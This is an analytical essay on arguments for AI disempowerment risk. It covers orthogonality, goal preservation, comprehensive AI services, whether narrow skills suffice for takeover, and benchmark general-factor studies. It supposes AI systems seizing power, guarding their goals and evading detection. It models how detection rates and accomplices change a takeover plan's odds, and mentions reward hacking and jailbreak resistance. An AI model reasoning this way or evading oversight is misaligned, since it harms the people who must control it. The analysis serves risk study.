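Even the reasoning that leads the maximiser to abandon paperclips serves its goal of making them. Häggström cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that serves no goal, so he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental.

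He then points out that "accessible" is ambiguous when applied to the closed thoughts. It could mean that a system can consider whether a statement is true, or that it can also conclude that the statement is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, but it will not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. More intelligence makes that conclusion less accessible because the statement is false.

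One of the ten thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means the number of Go games won, and that number stays the same, then killing everyone has zero utility and the thought is false. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the system can accept that the thought is true but irrelevant to Go. The system can have any of the ten thoughts without changing what it does.

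This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because it removes the need to defend a line between thoughts. When readers questioned Müller and Cannon online, much of the discussion was about the same point. Some readers said that the orthogonality thesis concerns what a system wants and doesn't limit its beliefs about ethics. Müller and Cannon replied that they interpret the thesis to mean that a system could not even consider whether a world with more pleasure and less pain is better. That interpretation is hard to get from Bostrom's wording, which mentions only levels of intelligence and final goals.

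One reader offered a thought experiment in which you are in a simulation, the people around you are not conscious, and everyone you love will suffer for ever unless white wins a game of Go. Bribery and world domination would then seem sensible, and honourable play irrelevant, even though you would still understand ethics as well as you do now.

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors is weaker than his answer about accessibility. He redescribes any machine that improves its goal as one that had a different goal all along, so no behaviour could count against his answer. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He has shown how a paperclip maximiser would reason, but not that a very capable machine would have a fixed goal. People mostly don't have one, which he attributes to confusion about what we want, and a machine that learned from human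 writing might share that confusion.

### If moral realism is true

Häggström leaves one way for his argument to fail, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It combines three claims:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any such agent that learns them will act on them.

If all three are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would discover that its goal was wrong and give it up. Häggström doubts this but does not rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk without removing it. For example, someone who gave the Tall Order a 20% chance of being true, and thought that it would make AI entirely safe, would lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 8%.

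Even a perfectly moral AI might not be safe, though. Häggström cites a possibility discussed by Bostrom, that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. In that case, a perfectly moral machine might use our atoms to build something that produces pleasure more efficiently than human brains do. Müller and Cannon also mention that extinction could be the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate this view.

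Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, with the idea of treating a system's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could settle almost anywhere according to the orthogonality thesis, but always settles at the same place according to the Tall Order. One intermediate possibility is that it could settle at any of a handful of places, some good for people and some terrible, in which case designers would have to start the system near a good one. In the online exchange, the authors said they had assumed that reflecting on goals would not produce random results. A reader answered that reflection might reliably lead to values hostile to people.

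In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that the Tall Order's third claim is less reassuring than it looks. Philosophers who hold the strong version of *moral internalism* believe that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it. They accept that some people can discuss ethics expertly without feeling motivated to behave well, but deny that these people make sincere moral judgements. A machine could likewise explain why killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Strong internalism would imply only that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

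Dung also reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably smaller.

*The domain of orthogonality* quotes Bostrom's reply to the realist objection. He writes that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An agent might be excellent at prediction, planning and choosing means without being fully rational in the wider sense needed to understand those facts.

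### Whether ability and good values develop together

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it could be true even if every machine that people are likely to build were kind. Some later objections concern what is likely. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a system that became superintelligent would acquire moral abilities by default. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models already have consistently good moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded request.

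*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to think that evolved intelligence comes with values, but those values need not suit anyone else, since a wolf's intelligence serves values that do not favour sheep.

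In reply to the developmental argument, Dung distinguishes being good at moral reasoning from caring about the result. He also cites reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify. Some video game systems, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. He leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the wide range of real-world abilities that a superintelligence would have. If only certain rewards can produce those abilities, great ability would limit a system's goals.

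In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge goal integrity itself by denying that a rational agent must protect its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She does not press it. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second she stops, but she no longer has the goal, so she is not failing to pursue anything she wants. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that she is never irrational about means and ends.

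A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall at that moment, and she is choosing something that will prevent it. Another participant puts the disagreement in terms of how an agent values the future. It might value each future state of the world, s, by the goal it has now, or by the goal it will have when that state arrives:

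by its present goal: E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …]

by its goal at the time: E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …]

Here V₀ is the value that the agent's present goal gives to a state, and V₁, V₂ and so on are the values that its later goals would give. An agent of the first type protects its goal, as Häggström expects. An agent of the second type would like to acquire a goal that is very easy to satisfy, which the participant finds strange. Southan's side replies that the paper claims only that changing goals would not be instrumentally irrational, and doesn't predict that agents will do so. Southan's side also grants that developers may build goal-preserving systems for other reasons, such as that people are roughly like that. So Häggström's step holds for an agent that judges the future by its present goal, and whether a system does so depends on its design and training.

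### Legg and Hutter's definition in both premises

Müller and Cannon class Legg and Hutter's definition as instrumental, so using it in both premises would give "intelligence" a single meaning. Armstrong makes the same proposal in *General purpose intelligence*, saying that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term than "intelligence" for what the orthogonality thesis is about.

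The definition also shows how an instrumental system could widen its frame. Suppose an agent earns 0.01 for every game of Go it wins, up to a total of 1, and a caretaker cuts the power after the 20th game unless the agent sends him a message. An agent that models only the board can earn at most 0.2, while one that also models the caretaker can send the message, win 100 games and earn the full 1. Legg and Hutter's measure ranks the second agent higher, even though it never evaluates whether Go is worth playing. Considering more of the world is thus part of instrumental intelligence when the environments are varied enough. AlphaGo cannot do this because its environment contains only a board.

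On this reading, the orthogonality thesis needs qualifying, because high universal intelligence is not compatible with every final goal. The measure counts only the rewards that each environment supplies, so an agent that cared only about paperclips and ignored those rewards would get a low score, however clever it was. But an agent with a high score will pursue whatever someone connects to its reward, as AIXI would. This is enough for the risk argument, since people could connect the reward to something harmful.

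The singularity claim fares worse under this repair, which removes the ambiguity but leaves the claim without proper support. The claim now means that a system with very high universal intelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. But even a near-maximal score would not prove that a machine could defeat people in this particular world.

### Carlsmith's conditions in place of intelligence

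The other repair replaces "intelligence" with Carlsmith's conditions: outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer power, agentic planning, and strategic awareness. These are closer to what an AI would need to escape human control, and Dung remarks that an AI might overpower humanity with superior ability in a few strategically important domains. The orthogonality thesis then becomes the claim that a system could meet these conditions and still have goals that are bad for people.

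Strategic awareness does bring back the ability to widen the frame. A system that understands how people gain and lose power must represent laws, money, off switches and its operators' likely reactions, far more than AlphaGo represents. If one of its tasks is persuasion, it will also need to know what people find fair or outrageous. Müller and Cannon could therefore ask again why its understanding would not include ethics.

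A strategically aware system may know that seizing power would be wrong by human standards. Carlsmith's argument needs the system to be able to seize power anyway, and Häggström's distinction between considering a moral claim and being moved by it also applies here. Railton's suggestion is a more serious problem for this repair than the charge of ambiguity, because training a system to understand people that well might also make it care about them. Only evidence about trained systems can settle whether it does. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* later recast the alignment problem as one about what AI systems take to be relevant.

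The repaired argument can also rely on a weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states only that making a system very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Müller and Cannon's objection does not refute this claim, which is enough to block the inference from great ability to good behaviour.

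The motive for seeking power comes instead from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that most final goals give a capable agent reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* grants for the sake of argument that goals are unrestricted and shows that Bostrom's version of this step still needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

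The singularity claim also has to be weakened. A reader told Müller and Cannon that most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence *could* be out of human control, and few think it certainly would be. Müller and Cannon accepted that the argument perhaps did not need certainty, and that it would then have a different form. But showing that two things could each happen does not show that they could happen together. Even if some capable systems could escape control and some could have bad goals, there might be no system that does both, for example because people always notice the bad goals in time. Carlsmith avoids this problem by making each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so he estimates the probability that capability, bad goals and loss of control occur together.

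## Whether competence at particular tasks is enough

Carlsmith's conditions suggest that arguments about AI risk could do without a definition of general intelligence. If we can list what AI systems would have to do to disempower humanity, it may not matter how intelligent they are. According to this *sufficiency thesis*, competence at some set of tasks is enough for disempowerment, and general intelligence is only one way to acquire it.

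Whether the thesis is true depends on how broad a task can be. If taking lasting control of the world counts as one task, the thesis is trivially true. If tasks are as narrow as writing one persuasive letter, no list of practical length would cover a takeover. The thesis is worth testing with tasks about as broad as those Carlsmith has in mind, such as hacking, persuasion, research and strategy. Even these differ greatly in breadth. Breaking into a familiar kind of network is a fairly definite job, while strategy includes dealing with almost anything an opponent might do.

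### Power from performance

The main reason to accept the thesis is that an action has the same effect however the agent learned to perform it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) imagines an expert who can still solve hard problems brilliantly but, because of a drug, can no longer form long-term memories. A general in the same condition might win a one-day battle, but would struggle in a campaign that depended on remembering the previous week.

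Drexler points out that people learn as they work, whereas AI developers routinely separate learning from work. Each released version of a program can work without learning anything, and new skills can be downloaded. A thousand self-driving cars can gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and a central training process can use all of it to improve the next version.

A deployed hacking program would not have to learn how to get past a new defence by itself, because its developers could retrain it and send an update. This supports the view that competence at particular tasks is enough, since the program that does the damage can be narrow. But some part of the larger system still has to learn, and people who wanted to stop the program could try to cut off its updates.

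### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler builds on this separation to describe a form of advanced AI with no general agent at its centre, which he calls comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. For example, a translation service might have superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate texts.

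Broad abilities come from combining narrower ones. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning and speech. Similarly, a company that runs a chemical plant needs chemists, engineers and accountants who know little about one another's work. Drexler observes that organisations already have superhuman ability in this form, because they do things that no individual could.

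Several specialised systems could likewise combine to carry out a plan that none of them could carry out alone. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky says it matters little whether one agent or a hundred are at work, if the whole behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way. Drexler doubts that a collection of services would behave like that. Most services have limited goals and limited time to reach them, and a translation service that spent its time acquiring computers would be worse at translating. However, the organisations that use the services might well seek power.

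CAIS also gives less support to the sufficiency thesis than it first appears to. Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively the "G" in AGI, because the services include developing new services. He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, a development service has to build a new tile, which takes extra time and computing power. The collection as a whole is therefore general, even if no single system in it is. A fixed set of services that couldn't develop new ones would be different and less capable.

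Drexler expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, because speed matters less for these decisions and a system that could make an excellent decision could recommend it to people instead. He accepts that people could use AI services to do harm or to build dangerous agents, and that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending them to.

Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted events quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. In his original report, he had expected diminishing returns from making one system cover all human knowledge. A single language model can now translate, write software and give advice, so one system may cover a much larger share of tasks than he expected.

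### Who combines the skills

A common objection is that combining skills is itself a general skill. Drexler's report contains a partial answer, because it describes how a fairly simple mechanism could match tasks to services. The mechanism represents each task and each service as a list of numbers, then looks for the service whose list points in the most similar direction:

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)

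Here t is the task's list, s is the service's list, t · s is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |t| and |s| are the lengths of the two lists treated as vectors. Suppose the entries measure how much a job involves text, images and planning. A request to describe a photograph might be (1, 1, 0). A captioning service at (0.9, 1, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.996 to this request, and a route planner at (0, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0. Real systems use tens to thousands of entries. The retailer Alibaba uses this kind of matching to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

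A dispatcher does not need to understand chemistry to send a question to the chemistry service. Drexler also describes a translation system in which a managing component passes sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks developed different specialities during training, though nobody had assigned them any.

But a dispatcher can find help only with a job that someone has already identified. Suppose a bid for power stalls because a judge in a small country freezes a bank account. Some part of the system has to identify the judge as an obstacle and work out what to do about her before any matching can begin. Dividing an open-ended goal into jobs, and revising those jobs when something unexpected happens, is much harder to reduce to a routine than matching.

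Combining skilled parts can also achieve less than one might hope. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech. Programs can exchange information much faster, so they may lose less of their combined ability, but someone still has to design a way for them to reach good decisions together.

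### A catastrophe from specialised systems

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that specialised systems could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds superintelligence. They describe a cyber weapon made of separate AI modules, with an operations module that directs the others. They survey existing tools and conclude that specialised AI can already perform nearly every stage of a cyberattack with little or no human help, and that the main remaining problem is getting the parts to work together.

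The argument that this could become a catastrophe, and not only a crime problem, rests on two further claims. The first is that states have reasons to build such weapons, because threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water gives them leverage, and that competition may push them to deploy the weapons before testing them properly. The second is that the software could copy itself. Defenders might never know whether they had removed every copy from the world's networks, whereas a robot that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition.

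Dubber and Lazar argue that computer networks are unusually orderly, since traffic follows fixed protocols and carries labels that a program can read. This is their reply to the objection that autonomous systems are fragile and fail when they meet something unexpected. Two malicious programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage, though neither could adapt. This is strong evidence that great harm does not require general intelligence.

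It is much weaker evidence about disempowerment. Dubber and Lazar use "catastrophe" for events with enormous losses, and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end of the scale. Humanity can suffer such a loss and still decide its own future. The defences Dubber and Lazar propose include manual controls and paper records, which would let people keep essential services running while they dealt with the attack. To cause a lasting loss of control, the weapon would have to overcome these defences too.

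The operations module is also the least specialised part of the design. In mid-2025 Dubber and Lazar considered it the weakest part, and said a reliable autonomous version was technically possible but did not yet exist. They expected progress because AI systems were learning to complete longer tasks. Their case therefore requires a component that can plan an operation and revise the plan when circumstances change, but it does not require superintelligence.

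### One competence that might produce the rest

A defender of the sufficiency thesis could shorten the list to skill at AI research alone. Good and Bostrom both treated this skill as central. In Drexler's version, AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips, benchmarks and training methods, none of which requires universal competence. AI could take over these jobs one at a time, and each advance would speed up the next. No machine would have to redesign itself, because research services would produce improved systems as separate products.

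The idea has prominent supporters. The philosopher Thorstad lists David Chalmers, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, along with Good and Bostrom, as defenders of the closely related "singularity hypothesis". Chollet rejected the idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The account of his objections below relies on the long quotations in Yudkowsky's reply.

Chollet's first objection is that all intelligence is specialised. The human brain comes prepared for a human body and a human upbringing, and he doubts that it would survive for long in the body of an octopus. He concludes that nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent just by improving its brain. He also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which Yudkowsky answers with a rule for predicting coin tosses that dates from the eighteenth century. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives

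probability of heads on the next toss = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

A program that always gives a 73% chance of heads is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. After 73 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule gives 74/102, or about 72.5%, which is almost as good. If the coin lands heads 7 times in 100, Laplace's rule gives about 8%, while the fixed program still gives 73%. Laplace's rule is more general in any world where coins have stable biases, although neither method beats guessing when every possible sequence is equally likely. People are more general still, because they would also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails.

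Yudkowsky grants that a broad learner needs some experience of a new problem. He objects to the inference that it needs a lot, since needing three days to master an octopus's body would hardly hold an AI back. His reply shows that specialisation comes in degrees and that a machine could be much less specialised than people, but not how much experience a machine would need to learn politics or war.

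Chollet also argues that if a better brain were enough, the most intelligent humans would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar, and that even Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average. The range of human ability is therefore a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached a far superhuman level at Go in three days by playing against itself, which no human could have done. This example refutes Chollet's inference, although Go is far easier to practise than politics or war.

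Chollet also says that human problem-solving depends mostly on books, tools and institutions, and that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that can include using technology. A very intelligent AI without access to laboratories or factories might accomplish little.

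Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to use ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. A standard formula for bottlenecks shows what this would require:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

where s is the share of development time that goes on thinking and k is how many times faster the thinking becomes. With k = 1,000, progress becomes 50 times faster only if thinking takes up about 98% of the time. If it takes up half, progress does not quite double in speed. The formula assumes that researchers go on working as before, however, and Yudkowsky expects them to switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner. The dispute therefore turns on how far careful thought can replace large experiments in AI research.

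Finally, Chollet claims that science has progressed at a roughly linear pace, and that self-improving systems always run into bottlenecks that prevent exponential growth. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. That refutes the general claim, but exponential growth can be slow. An economy growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but says that improving one part typically turns another part into the bottleneck. This version of his objection is about how fast systems can improve, and does not rule out improvement.

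Yudkowsky says his reply tests only Chollet's arguments and does not try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, so the AI-research route remains possible but unproven. This route also supports only part of the sufficiency thesis. Skill at AI research is enough to start the process, but the systems that eventually take power have acquired many other skills.

### What a fixed list leaves out

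A plan to take control would meet obstacles that nobody had foreseen. Suppose a system's skills cover 90% of the obstacles it might meet. If obstacles arose at random, it would get past 20 in a row only 12% of the time. With 99% coverage, it would do so 82% of the time.

However, opponents do not choose obstacles at random. Once they find one the system cannot handle, they will use it again, and the other 99% of its skills will help very little. This is the best argument that a long contest requires more than a fixed set of skills.

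It is also hard to say in advance which competences belong on the list. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of a modern air conditioner to someone in 1517, who could not recognise it as a way to cool a house because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. A very capable AI might likewise use methods that its evaluators would not recognise as routes to power. So even if every skill on the list is dangerous, a system with none of them might still be unsafe.

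Someone who accepts the sufficiency thesis could reply that a system may never have to adapt if its plan is short enough that every important step is over before people understand what is happening and can respond. But disempowerment has to last, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and in different circumstances, so some may be able to adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone arguing that the outcome would be permanent has to explain how a system that relied on a short plan would prevent those people's efforts in advance or deal with them afterwards.

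### Five steps with the same average

Suppose a plan has five steps, all of them necessary, and success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. An uneven system succeeds 99% of the time at four of the steps and 5% of the time at the last. An even system succeeds 80% of the time at every step. Their average success rates are almost the same, at 80.2% and 80%, but their chances of completing the plan are very different:

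uneven system: 0.99⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.048

even system: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328

The uneven system completes the plan about 5% of the time and the even system about 33% of the time. An average cannot show this difference, because a high score on one step makes up for a low score on another. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a weighted average over environments, and Chollet's measure is an average over tasks, so both can miss a gap that blocks the whole plan. If the five steps were separate environments of equal weight, the uneven system would score slightly higher on universal intelligence.

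Their measure also includes environments that contain the whole plan, where the even system would do better, but it gives such complex environments almost no weight. A user of Chollet's measure could make the whole plan a single task and give it a high value, but would first have to know the plan.

The result changes if someone else can perform the difficult last step or if the systems can try again. The table assumes that this helper succeeds 90% of the time and that repeated attempts are independent.

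| Situation | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 5% | 33% |
| A helper performs the last step | 86% | 37% |
| Up to two attempts at each step | 10% | 82% |
| Up to ten attempts at each step | 40% | Almost 100% |

If the uneven system gets help with the skill it lacks, it becomes much more dangerous than the even one. That help could come from another AI system, a criminal group or an employee who does not know what the work is for. An evaluator who tested the uneven system alone and saw it fail would badly underestimate the danger. Stopping people and other systems from supplying the missing skill can therefore be as useful as keeping the AI from learning it.

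Repeated attempts help only if people do not stop them. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that people detect a failed attempt and end the plan. A system that keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped then succeeds with probability

p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

For the uneven system's last step, p is 0.05. If people detect one failure in 100, the system has about an 81% chance of completing the whole plan. That chance falls to about 33% if they detect one in ten, and to 9% if they detect half.

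A success rate of 5% can also mean different things. It might mean that the system succeeds by luck about once in 20 attempts, in which case trying again helps. Or it might mean that evaluators think there is a 5% chance that the system has the necessary skill. If it lacks the skill, a thousand attempts will fail unless it learns something from them. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from test results that report only one attempt per task.

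The multiplication applies to one plan with fixed steps. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against a general formula for AI risk that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors, because different routes to catastrophe depend on different factors. A system with a 5% chance of succeeding by one route might have a much better chance by another that avoids the difficult step, and a general planner is good at finding such routes.

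### Three claims about generality

People who say that disempowerment requires general intelligence may mean any of three claims. The *logical claim* is that disempowerment without general intelligence is impossible. The *practical claim* is that no realistic plan would succeed without it. The *developmental claim* is only that AI systems will probably acquire the dangerous competences by becoming general.

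AI could disempower humanity without being generally intelligent. In principle, a program with a fixed set of responses could happen to have the right one for everything people did. More realistically, a small group of people could use several narrow systems to seize permanent control, supplying the necessary general intelligence themselves.

The practical claim is plausible for a long contest against people who respond, because something has to notice new problems and find ways around them. That could be the AI system itself, a training process that keeps updating it, or human allies, so the practical claim is much weaker than the claim that one AI system must be general. It is also less plausible for a plan that is too quick for people to respond.

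The developmental claim depends on how developers make systems skilled. They can train a system separately for each task, or train it broadly and rely on its skills carrying over to new tasks. Separate training might be enough for hacking, but nobody can practise a takeover realistically, so skill at it would have to carry over from other tasks. Drexler cautions that specialisation has strong advantages when bodies of knowledge are largely unrelated.

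The arguments about disempowerment rely on different claims:

| Argument | Role of general intelligence | What would have to be general |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Developmental: skill at machine design leads to it | The machines that result |
| Bostrom | Practical: the system must overcome opposition | The system, once it has filled its gaps |
| Carlsmith | None in the capability premise, but practical in the step to permanent disempowerment | One system or many together |
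| Yudkowsky and Soares | Part of the premise, since superhuman steering is broad | Usually one system |
| Karnofsky | Part of the premise, since each copy can do any remote job | Each copy |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Practical: machines must also take over new kinds of work | The AI industry as a whole |
| Bengio and colleagues, active scenarios | Practical, to an extent that experts dispute | Usually one system |

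Yudkowsky and Soares build breadth into their premises, as does Karnofsky, but this does not make the logical claim true. Karnofsky's population of AI workers could probably defeat humanity even if none of them could write poetry. Carlsmith comes closest to the sufficiency thesis, because his capability premise requires only competence at some set of tasks that confer power. But his later premise, that power-seeking grows until people are permanently disempowered, is harder to satisfy with a fixed set of skills.

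If the developmental claim is true, a test of general ability could still be a useful proxy for danger, provided the dangerous competences tend to improve together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cautions against assuming broad ability from excellent performance on one type of task, or ruling it out because of failure at a seemingly obvious one. So an evaluator who had seen the uneven system succeed at four steps would still have to test the fifth.

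## Whether dangerous skills appear separately or together in present systems

How well a test of general ability indicates danger depends on whether dangerous skills improve together. If the models that do best on ordinary tests are also the best at hacking and persuasion, evaluators could treat one high score as a warning of several dangerous skills, including some they had not thought to test. If the skills develop separately, a model with an unremarkable score might still have a dangerous one.

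### Looking for a common factor

Psychologists have asked the same question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single underlying ability, g, contributed to all of them. His idea led to factor analysis, which treats each score as partly the product of a shared ability. Applied to AI, the models take the place of people and benchmarks take the place of mental tests:

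score of model i on test j = λⱼ × gᵢ + whatever is specific to that test

Here gᵢ is the model's level of shared ability, and λⱼ, the test's *loading*, is how strongly scores on the test depend on that ability. Researchers rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. If there is only one shared ability, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The shared ability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation between models on the first test and 0.8², or 64%, on the second.

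A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If all K tests correlate with one another at r, the share it captures is

share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

The share is about 75% for 12 tests with a correlation of 0.73, compared with about 8% for 12 unrelated tests. A large share therefore means the scores rise and fall together, but it does not explain why.

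### What the analyses found

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models from the public repository Hugging Face. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) separately analysed models trained only to predict text and models trained to hold conversations.

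Three analyses found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) each used a public leaderboard, and Zhu also included four benchmarks of paid professional work. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) looked at how the pattern had changed over time.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation captured by the first factor or component |
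|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ren and colleagues, text prediction | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues, conversation | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90.0% |

The methods differ, so small differences between the percentages mean little. For comparison, a general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variation in people's scores.

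The research organisation Epoch AI relies on this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models released years apart. Among benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between different types. Epoch AI also analysed the data behind the index, estimating many missing scores, and found that the first principal component captured only about half of the variation (*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*).

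Other factors can exist alongside a strong first factor. Ilić and Gignac found that one factor alone fitted their data poorly, and added a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Nine of their 12 tests came from the same collection of exam questions, and none tested spatial ability, which probably made the general factor look stronger. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors in 29 models, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in 60 models. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends on the rule for deciding which are large enough to count.

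### From exam questions to dangerous knowledge

Most of these benchmarks test skills such as mathematics and coding. Ren and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about hazards in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Knowledge of these hazards correlated with the general score at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. They report these figures as negative because they count ignorance of hazards as safety. Two American college admission tests in mathematics, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 0.815, so the general score predicted dangerous knowledge about as well as one of these tests predicts the other.

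Even so, such a proxy can be wrong about individual models. If 0.86 is an ordinary correlation between normally distributed scores, about one model in 40 would score at least one standard deviation higher on knowledge of cybersecurity hazards than its general score predicts. An evaluator comparing dozens of models should therefore expect to find one.

The general score gives a fair idea of what a model knows, but it is much worse at predicting how the model will behave. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting prompts designed to get round their safety training, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave, including one that tests whether they refuse harmful tasks. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, too low to infer a common safety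 factor.

### Why the scores might rise together

Two skills could improve together across AI models without having anything to do with each other, because later models usually have more computing power and data behind them. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary quite well among children aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but it predicts almost nothing among ten-year-olds.

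Researchers can adjust for this. If two skills correlate with each other at r, and each correlates with release date at d, the correlation that remains after allowing for date is

adjusted r = (r − d²) / (1 − d²)

If r is 0.75 and d is 0.8, the adjusted correlation is about 0.31. Correlations between real benchmarks seem to fall less than this. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no reduction at all.

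Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier analyses was largely a stand-in for size. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size from an older leaderboard, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping internet text and try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Two models might therefore be good at the same things because they were trained on the same text.

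Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers do that work for customers who want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

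A weak second component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", provides a little evidence for the contingent world, though its statistical significance was only borderline. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models. This pattern matches Anthropic's known interest in coding agents, which suggests that extra work on one skill does not automatically improve the others.

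Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning systems arrived in September 2024. The later group contained four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Zhu's figure of 79.4%, found in July 2026, does not suggest that the factor has since disappeared, although the benchmarks were different.

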